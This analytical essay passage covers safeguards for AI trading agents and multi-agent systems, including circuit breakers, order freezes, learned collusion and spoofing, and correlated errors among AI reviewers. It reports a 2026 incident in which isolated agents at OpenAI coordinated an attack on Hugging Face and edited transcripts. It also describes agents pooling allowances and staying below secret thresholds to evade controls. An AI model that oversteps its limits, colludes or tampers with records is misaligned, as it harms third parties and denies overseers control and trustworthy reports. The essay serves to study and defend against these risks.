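A pause works better if the cause of the selling disappears while trading is stopped. Mizuta and Yagi (2023), in *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges*, simulated faulty sell orders in a market of 1,000 traders who followed fixed rules. Without a safeguard, the price fell about 20%. In one setting, a price limit reduced the fall to 13% and a circuit breaker reduced it to 9%. The price limit did worse because unfilled sell orders piled up and blocked the recovery. The circuit breaker helped because part of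 the faulty-order period passed while trading was halted. Mizuta and Yagi limit their conclusion to mistaken orders in individual stocks, so it does not cover a trader who sells on purpose and still wants to sell after the halt.

### Freezing orders and limiting losses outside the model

Two other controls worked much better in Wang and Saxena's market. Both act on the agents' orders without waiting for a language model's decision.

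One safeguard freezes the agents' new orders for ten minutes if the price falls within a minute by more than three times its usual variation. That threshold is about 20 cents on the $100 share, by a rough calculation from the size of the random price movements, so the freeze starts long before LULD would. It reduced the fall after the fake headline from about 9.6% to 1.1% and stopped the agents from deepening the outside crash. Unlike an exchange pause, it stops only the agents, so other traders can keep buying.

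The other control stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3% and caps its position at 300 shares. It also kept the outside crash at 9.2%. It was less reliable against the headline because the agents sold before they had lost anything, and the headline still caused a crash in 6% of runs with 400 agents. With both controls on, the agents never deepened a fall by more than 1.1 percentage points in any of the 15 versions of the market tested.

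Stop-losses, the automatic sell orders that triggered one another in May 2010, had the opposite effect. When they were used with the same 3% threshold, 400 of 450 shocks turned into collapses of more than half the price. In a volatile market, one sale of 300 shares could lower the simulated price by up to 60 cents, so five sales in quick succession could lower it by $3 and trigger more stop-losses. The freeze did not help because the stop-losses bypassed it.

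In the simulation, owners usually did better when their agents stopped trading and kept losing shares than when they sold them, even when the bad news was true. When the share's real value fell by 8%, 400 agents without controls pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and their owners lost more than they would have by holding. With the controls, the price stayed close to the new value. But an owner who has borrowed money or needs cash that day may be unable to wait, and Subrahmanyam's work on halts centres on this problem.

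#### False halts and deliberate ones

A threshold of 20 cents also stops agents when nothing is wrong. In a calm hour, the freeze stopped 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. Each freeze lasted ten minutes, so the Gemini agents were frozen for about 24 minutes of the hour. Raising the threshold from three to five times the usual variation lowered the averages to 0.2 for DeepSeek and 1.5 for Gemini and still gave good protection. With the freeze and the loss limits together, the Gemini agents' trading fell by more than half, though much of that drop seems to come from the 300-share cap, which prevented them from buying.

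A threshold this low would also be easy to trigger on purpose. In the calm simulated market, selling about 500 shares at once would lower the price by 20 cents. Someone with about $50,000 of shares could therefore stop hundreds of agents from trading for ten minutes. The attacker in the experiment only publishes headlines and never tries this.

The agents do not try to beat the controls either. They follow fixed habits that the researchers measured beforehand and are not trained to anticipate a freeze. An agent that learned from experience might discover that its orders fail after a 20-cent fall and start selling after 10 cents, as human traders sell ahead of a known halt. The results are therefore good evidence that automatic freezes and loss limits help against herding and hoaxes, but they don't show how these controls would fare against agents that adapt.

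Wang and Saxena tested a third control, which lets an agent act on a headline only if a second source confirms it. This removed the headline's effect completely but had no effect on crashes that began with falling prices. When the check failed for half of 400 agents, the headline still caused a crash in 88% of runs. Some of the real hoaxes came through a hacked news account or a press-release service, so checking who published a story would not have been enough.

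In a review of 15 published designs for AI trading agents, none could stop trading without waiting for a language model. Seven of the designs have public code, and none of those seven enforces a loss or position limit outside the model. The designs are research prototypes that do not place real orders, so a broker could still add these limits. European rules already require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their open orders at once.

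### Learning to collude

Trading programs that learn from their profits can do damage that none of these controls would detect. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, placed several such programs in a simulated market where each had information about an asset's value. When a program trades heavily on its information, the price moves quickly towards the true value, which leaves less profit for everyone. If all the programs hold back, they share a larger profit, but any one of them could earn more for one round by trading heavily.

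The programs used Q-learning, a simple form of trial-and-error learning. Each program kept a table of estimated payoffs for every trade size in every situation and updated one entry after each round using its profit. At first it often chose trades at random, and later it nearly always chose the one with the highest estimate. The programs could not communicate and had no instructions to cooperate, but they still learned to trade less aggressively and earned more than they would have by competing.

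In some markets they did this by watching the price. If the price had responded only moderately to the last piece of news, they held back again. If it had responded strongly, which suggested that somebody had traded heavily, they all traded heavily for a while. In an invented example, suppose each of two programs earns 10 a round when both hold back, 7 when both trade heavily, and 14 when it alone trades heavily. A program that trades heavily alone for one round, and then faces three rounds in which both trade heavily, earns 35 over the four rounds. It would have earned 40 if both had held back throughout.

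This works only if the price reveals what the others did. When too much random trading obscured that, the programs often traded cautiously for a different reason, a bias in how they learned. Suppose heavy trading really earns 10 on average and cautious trading earns 8. If bad luck lowers a program's estimate for heavy trading to 6, the program stops trading heavily and may never correct the estimate. If good luck raises the estimate to 14, the program keeps trading heavily and soon corrects it. Mistakes that favour caution therefore last longer. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity" and call watching the price "artificial intelligence".

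Neither form of collusion would trigger a circuit breaker. Circuit breakers respond to large price movements, and when the programs hold back, prices move less on news than they should. Investigators enforcing competition law may also miss the collusion, because they usually look for communication or a shared intention.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement and so requires intent. He has a point about the definition, which matters for deciding whom to punish, but other investors get the same worse prices whatever the behaviour is called. The more serious doubt is whether the result carries over from a simple learning method in a simulated market to trading firms that use many different methods and change them often.

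### Learning to manipulate

A program can also learn to manipulate prices without any notion of fraud. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) suggests this could happen, for example, if prices don't respond to trades in proportion to their size. Suppose a trade moves the price by a number of cents equal to the square root of the number of shares. Buying 100 shares in ten lots of 10 raises the price by about 32 cents, and the average purchase costs about 17 cents more than the starting price. Selling all 100 at once lowers the price by only 10 cents, to about 22 cents above the starting price. The trader makes about 4 cents a share without knowing anything about the company. A program that tries enough combinations of trades could find such a pattern because it is profitable.

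*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing learning programs against market controls. Its simulated market had gates that reject an order before it reaches the market and alerts that flag suspicious patterns afterwards. Automated search methods found ways of trading that evaded the alert rules. A separate detector that learned from examples caught all 2,400 evasive sessions in the test, but it also flagged 15% of the sessions of a large, honest trader quoting prices to both buyers and sellers.

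In the same study, Nandi and colleagues gave ordinary trading tasks to two of Anthropic's language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Neither learned to spoof. Every alert came from an agent trading with itself, when a new order matched one it already had in the market. Sonnet did this in 10 of 30 sessions when it had to quote prices without a gate or a reminder about conduct. The gates stopped all such trades, but Sonnet also completed about 15% less legitimate trading, mainly because it could place orders at fewer prices. Nandi and colleagues warn that a session without alerts does not prove that an agent is behaving well, since a gate can reject the orders that would have caused an alert.

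Sonnet was also asked to look for ways around the alert rules, and it refused in all 240 rounds. That is reassuring about one model given one set of instructions, but a person willing to evade the rules could use a search program, which would not refuse.

Simulations had produced manipulation well before these studies. In 2020, Mizuta ran a genetic algorithm, which keeps and varies the most profitable strategies, in a market with trend-following traders, and it found a pump-and-dump pattern. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes an experiment in which a program whose only goal was profit discovered spoofing, provided it could place and cancel orders. In another experiment, a program learned to disguise its spoofing as honest trading. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes a 2022 study by Shearer and colleagues in which a program learned to manipulate a financial benchmark.

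The same review reports a more encouraging result from Wang and Wellman (2020), who found that manipulators could adapt their spoofing to evade better and better detectors, but that the spoofing became less effective as they did so. A detector may therefore be worth having even if manipulators can evade it, because false orders that look more like honest ones may mislead other traders less.

### The Bank of England's warnings

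The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) warned that trading models built on the same data or software might take similar positions and sell together in a crisis. It also described how models might act strategically, learning that they make more money when markets are under stress and then acting to make stress more likely. They might also collude or manipulate prices without their managers intending or knowing about it.

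The Bank presented these as future possibilities. It said autonomous AI trading did not yet appear to be widespread, although some firms were experimenting with it. One obstacle was a shortage of good training data in many markets, which could cause models to behave unpredictably in unfamiliar conditions.

By 2026 the Bank of England was testing for some of these dangers. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor, told Parliament in a letter that the tests would focus on herding that could make a sell-off worse, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). In her June speech, *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said it was up to central banks to make sure that "the next technology surprise does not become a test of financial stability". An AI-generated summary on an OECD website, *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026),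 adds that the Bank was researching "kill switches" for AI. The summary of the Bank's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) instead stresses the threat that advanced AI poses to cyber security and to firms' ability to keep operating.

A kill switch that works automatically and outside the model resembles the order freeze in Wang and Saxena's market. If a person has to decide when to use the switch, it may come too late for a crash that lasts four minutes.

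### Learning agents and circuit breakers

None of these experiments trains AI agents against a circuit breaker. Each includes either traders that adapt or a trading halt, but not both.

| Study | Do the traders adapt? | Market safeguards tested |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Saxena | No, they follow measured habits | LULD, order freeze, loss limits, source checks |
| Nandi and colleagues | Yes, search methods look for weaknesses | Order gates and alerts |
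| Dou and colleagues | Yes, by Q-learning | No trading halt |
| Mizuta and Yagi | No, they follow fixed rules | Price limit and circuit breaker |

None of these studies documents a live case in which an AI agent learned by itself to manipulate prices, collude or provoke a halt. Learning software is already used in real trading, and the SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning, according to Dou and colleagues. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none has occurred, because trading records seldom show why a program placed an order, and the program's owner may not know either.

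A simulation could at least show whether agents learn to exploit a trading halt. Researchers could let profit-seeking programs learn in the same market with and without a circuit breaker, as Ackert and colleagues did with human traders. If the programs began selling earlier to avoid a halt, but only in the market with the circuit breaker, they would have learned the magnet effect. If they also pushed the price towards the threshold when they stood to gain from a halt, they would have learned to trigger the circuit breaker on purpose.

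## Keeping goal-pursuing AI agents apart

AI agents can also pass failures to one another outside financial markets. Suppose one agent collects suppliers' prices, another places orders and a third pays the invoices. If the first misreads a price of $1,000 as $10, the second may order a hundred times too much and the third may pay before anyone notices. Perrow would call these agents tightly coupled. Their owner can loosen the coupling by slowing the agents down or keeping them apart.

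### Separation, limits and pauses

The most thorough buffer is to run each copy of an agent in its own closed environment, where it can't reach the others or their files. A milder version lets an agent connect only to the services its task requires. Rate limits restrict how many requests an agent can make in a minute, and delays hold back an important action for a while. A cap on what one agent can affect might let it spend no more than $500, or change files in only one folder. All of these are standing limits. A pause that stops the agents when something looks wrong is a triggered buffer, so it works only if a person or program notices the problem in time.

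Separating agents reduces the number of routes a failure can take. A thousand agents that can all contact one another form about 500,000 pairs. If their owner divides them into ten groups of 100 with no links between the groups, only about 50,000 pairs remain, and a false instruction that starts in one group can reach at most 99 other agents. But this works only if the groups have no indirect links either. A database that every group can read and change connects them all, even if agents can't message anyone outside their own group.

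### An insulated market for agents

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) combined many of these buffers in one proposal, *Distributional AGI Safety*. They think artificial general intelligence, a system able to do any task that people routinely do, may first arise from a network of agents with narrower skills. One agent might find company filings, another extract the figures and a third analyse them, together producing a financial report that none could write alone. Tests of individual agents could miss what the group can do.

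They would therefore have agents trade services in a market closed off from the open internet, the real financial system and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside information only through vetted channels, and people would check actions that affect the outside world. The market would also have internal walls. For example, an agent in the part that runs code could reach the part that holds data only through a slow, monitored gateway.

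The market's circuit breakers would respond to signs of trouble, such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents or one group taking over a resource. At the first tier, the market might charge the fastest agents more or slow them down. In a more serious case, it could pause all non-essential activity until someone worked out what was happening.

Starting with mild measures is sensible because an agent that expects only to be slowed down has little reason to hurry, just as hardly anyone sells shares early to avoid a five-second trading pause. The exemption for essential activity is riskier because it gives every owner a reason to have their agents' work classed as essential.

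Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a completely closed market would have little economic value. Each opening that makes the market useful could also let a failure spread beyond it. They also doubt that people can check everything that passes through. If the agents request 10,000 outside actions an hour and each check takes two minutes, more than 330 people must be checking at any moment.

These walls and circuit breakers are part of the market's design, which is one of four layers of protection. The others are safety requirements for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation such as liability and insurance. Tomašev and colleagues expect every layer to have weaknesses, but they consider the whole system robust if the layers' failures are "largely uncorrelated". This is a weaker condition than the independence engineers assume when they multiply failure rates.

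### Why an agent might work around a buffer

Whether a buffer holds depends partly on the agent's task. Suppose each agent is limited to reading 100 records a minute. An agent that needs only 20 a minute has no reason to evade the limit, so the limit only has to guard against faults, such as a loop that keeps requesting the same record.

Suppose an agent has to copy 60,000 records in five hours, but the limit of 6,000 an hour means the job would take ten. The agent could report that it will be late, copy half of the records, or look for another way to get them. If its training rewarded only finished tasks, it may well look for another way. The limit would be an obstacle to finishing the task, like a missing file, so the agent could look for a way around it without malice, or even an opinion about the limit.

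Programs that pursue a score have long done things their designers did not intend. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) mentions a boat-racing program that learned to circle one area and hit the same targets for points instead of finishing the race.

Agents can also get around a per-agent limit by coordinating. If nine other agents help with the copying, each using its own allowance, all ten can finish in an hour without any of them exceeding the limit. An owner who wants to limit the group therefore needs a cap on the total as well as on each agent, though the total cap can also slow down agents doing unrelated work.

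Agents may coordinate without exchanging messages. Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high by watching the market, much as Dou and colleagues' trading programs did. Blocking messages between agents would not prevent this if they could still see prices.

Tomašev and colleagues also cite Hammond and colleagues (2025) on two dangers of groups of agents, collusion and failure to coordinate. Separation makes collusion harder but can make coordination failures more likely. For example, two agents that can't communicate may both order the same spare part because neither knows the other has ordered it.

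### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents in a test at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

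The agents' reasoning fits the case where a buffer blocks a task. They were trying to pass their test, and many had tasks that were impossible as set. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that the agents recognised the attack as outside their assignment but expected it to help the group. They were also generally inclined to help their peers. One researcher told METR that the agents' training had included some collaboration with other agents, which may partly explain this.

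A single incident is enough to show that agents can coordinate on a large scale when their developer expects them to be apart, but not how often this happens. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, and METR studied the ones that took part in the attack. About 95% of these were copies of one research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. METR did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The incident therefore does not show that a stronger separation would also have failed.

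Other incidents make it less likely that the case was a fluke. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) describes several in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic crossed the boundaries set for them and acted on real systems without specific permission. But a list of failures doesn't show how many similar tests ended without one.

Commentators disagreed about the lesson. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot". Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argues in AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test* that basic engineering practices would have prevented it. In her view, talk of the agents' autonomy and intent lets OpenAI avoid responsibility. Both could be right, since a preventable failure can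 still be a warning of what happens when developers omit safeguards. But METR's investigation can't confirm that basic practices would have prevented the incident, because the safeguards were outside its scope.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), published nine days before METR's report, applied Perrow's theory instead. It compared the incident to the Morris worm of 1988, a student's experiment that got out of control and reached about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet at the time. The worm led to the founding of an emergency response team, but a wider network of such teams took more than 15 years to build. The essay recommended building a similar response capacity for AI agents more quickly than that, rather than prohibiting whole categories of experiments.

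"Normal accident" is a doubtful label here. Perrow's criterion requires that OpenAI played safe, which Khlaaf denies, and the agents worked together on purpose. The recommendation doesn't depend on the label, though, because people will need to respond quickly whether or not the next failure is an accident.

### Whether the layers fail together

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examined seven techniques for making AI systems safe and seven conditions in which they might fail. They tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these failure conditions, although with notable differences. One of the seven conditions is that developers are unwilling to make sacrifices for safety, such as accepting a less capable system.

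That condition also threatens the agent market. Tomašev and colleagues worry that carefully checked agents will be slower and more expensive, and so will lose business to others. A company in a hurry might cut back on testing, monitoring and separation at the same time, which would weaken three layers for the same reason.

Dung and Mai's analysis is theoretical and mostly covers ways of training or designing the AI system itself. It suggests that several training techniques may amount to fewer separate layers than their number implies. Dung and Mai left out monitoring and other outside controls, which they consider promising because these controls are so different from training and design methods. Their analysis therefore does not show that Tomašev's four layers would fail together.

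#### Reviewers that make the same mistakes

Researchers have measured something similar in AI models, which companies increasingly use to check other models' work. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when the models came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors became more similar as models improved, and warned that people may come to rely on AI oversight just as the models come to share more blind spots.

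The 60% figure measures how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong at once, which matters more for a safeguard. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) comes closer to measuring this. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o and models from Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

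Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If their misses have a correlation of *r*, the chance that both miss the same action is 0.1² + *r* × 0.1 × 0.9. That chance is 1% if the misses are independent and 2.8% if *r* is 0.2. If *r* is 0.77, it is 7.9%, so the second reviewer adds very little. Reviewers may differ more about dangerous actions than about forecasts, and 7.9% is not an estimate for a real system.

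Adding many more reviewers may not solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong sometimes outvoted those that were right because the wrong ones mostly agreed with one another.

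A safeguard can instead block an action if any reviewer objects, so a dangerous action gets through only if every reviewer misses it. But false alarms also add up. If 15 reviewers each wrongly and independently object to 2% of harmless actions, together they will block about 26% of them. A few reviewers with different weaknesses would be more practical. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives an example in which a mixed group of models averaging 72% accuracy found the right answer, while a group of mostly related models averaging 81% did not. The example doesn't show how often mixed groups do better.

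A safeguard that isn't an AI model should differ even more. A bank that refuses payments above $500 will still refuse them when a language model misreads an invoice. Wang and Saxena's simulated trading agents likewise did far less damage when a control outside the model could freeze their orders.

#### One failure that weakens several layers

Even safeguards of different kinds can fail together if agents find a way to communicate, because several of them depend on the agents being kept apart. Agents that communicate can pool their separate allowances, as in the copying example, and tell one another where a secret threshold lies. If the market relies on agents' reputations, they can also vouch for one another.

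The proposal's safeguards also share a dependency on the central systems that identify agents and enforce the rules. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a powerful group of people or agents could capture these systems, then switch off the safeguards or use them for its own purposes.

### The case for ordinary safety engineering

Narayanan and Kapoor think established engineering methods can handle most of these dangers. They see many options between trusting an AI model's values and having a person approve everything it does: audits, monitoring, circuit breakers, reversible actions, and fail-safes that put a malfunctioning system into a safe state. They also recommend "least privilege", the rule from computer security that a system should have only the access its task requires. As in Leveson's approach to accidents and sabotage, an engineer can use most of these methods without knowing why the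 system might misbehave.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue for placing the main defences where harm would occur rather than in the model. A model that writes a persuasive email may have no information about whether the email is an advertisement or part of a fraud, but an email filter can check for suspicious patterns whoever wrote it. They expect the same defences to help against an AI system that acts against its developer's intentions.

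They regard such a catastrophe as speculative, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They argue that companies won't trust a system with important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones, so a robot that stole paperclips because somebody had asked for them quickly would not be given more important work. They accept that some AI systems have already shown forms of deception, but treat this as an engineering problem that defenders can address by examining a model's internal workings and using AI themselves.

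In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute), they develop the idea of resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They argue that restricting who may have powerful AI relies on a single chokepoint, while resilience spreads defences across society. The essay is mainly about people who misuse AI. In it, they admit that earlier changes in computer security were painful and that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk without more investment. In their 2025 essay, they likewise worry about one AI agent controlling almost every consumer device, much as Perrow worried about large concentrations of chlorine.

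The Hugging Face incident partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's account. The failure came to light in a test, and OpenAI told METR that it had since deactivated the main model and restricted access to it. But testing is the stage at which they expect developers to catch bad behaviour, and this test itself harmed another company. If Khlaaf is right, the necessary engineering existed and a leading developer did not use it. That would be encouraging about the methods, but it would count against their expectation that market forces will often be enough to make companies control AI well. They do want regulation to fill the gaps.

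The opposing case doesn't require agents to be malicious or vastly more intelligent than people. An agent that is reliable when tested alone can still contribute to harm in a group, and each agent's owner may be responsible for only a small part of that harm. If the defenders' AI has the same blind spots as the agents it monitors, better AI on both sides may not help the defenders as much as Narayanan and Kapoor hope.

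Both sides recommend circuit breakers, limited access and several layers of defence, but they disagree about how often agents will have both the ability and the reason to defeat several layers at once. Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger case for a single agent with a modest task and few permissions. Their case is weaker for thousands of agents that share computer systems and work on tasks they can't complete within the rules.

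### Benefits that survive adaptation

A cap on losses still works when every agent knows about it, as long as the agents can't tamper with whatever enforces it. If 1,000 agents may each spend $500, they can lose $500,000 together. If their bank also caps their total spending at $20,000 a day, they can lose at most $20,000 that day, whether by mistake or by working together to cause the loss. The drawback for the owner is that the cap also blocks spending above that limit when the agents have a good reason for it.

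Delays can also work against strategic agents. An agent that knows an irreversible action must wait an hour can submit it an hour earlier, but reviewers still get an hour to examine it. The delay helps only if they are watching. In the Hugging Face incident, more than two days passed between the first messages on the agents' main channel and the start of the attack.

Records are more vulnerable, because agents that expect an inspection have a reason to change them. METR estimates that it had records of slightly more than 90% of the agents' relevant activity, enough to reconstruct much of what happened. But agents had altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The changes METR found were obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler changes. A developer can protect records better by copying them immediately to a system the agents cannot reach.

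A buffer can also make misconduct more expensive. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents put down a deposit before important work and lose it if they misbehave. With a $10,000 deposit and a 20% chance of detection, the expected penalty is $2,000. That may deter an owner who would gain less than that from misconduct, but an agent trained only to finish its task may ignore the money. METR found agents that risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Penalties therefore make more sense for the companies that build and run the agents.

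Extra obstacles can help even if the agents ignore penalties. If each extra step in a plan has an independent 10% chance of raising an alarm, five extra steps have a 41% chance of raising at least one.

A pause that starts at a fixed threshold depends much more on agents not anticipating it. Suppose the market pauses if transactions triple within a minute. Agents that begin with 1,000 transactions a minute and multiply that number by 2.9 every minute will reach about 205,000 after five minutes without triggering a pause. A ceiling of 10,000 transactions a minute would stop them in the third minute.

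Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to stay just below known thresholds in this way, and recommend keeping the thresholds secret and changing them. Secrecy works better if the agents are separate, because otherwise the rest can learn from one agent's halt. Secrecy doesn't stop agents that know a pause is possible from hurrying to finish the riskiest part of a task first. An agent might also cause a pause on purpose if the pause would stop a competitor.

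A pause still stops faults and agents that haven't anticipated it, and people can use it once they notice a problem. But it also has to stop any work the agents have handed to other systems. If an agent has passed half of its task to an outside service, stopping only the agent leaves that half running.
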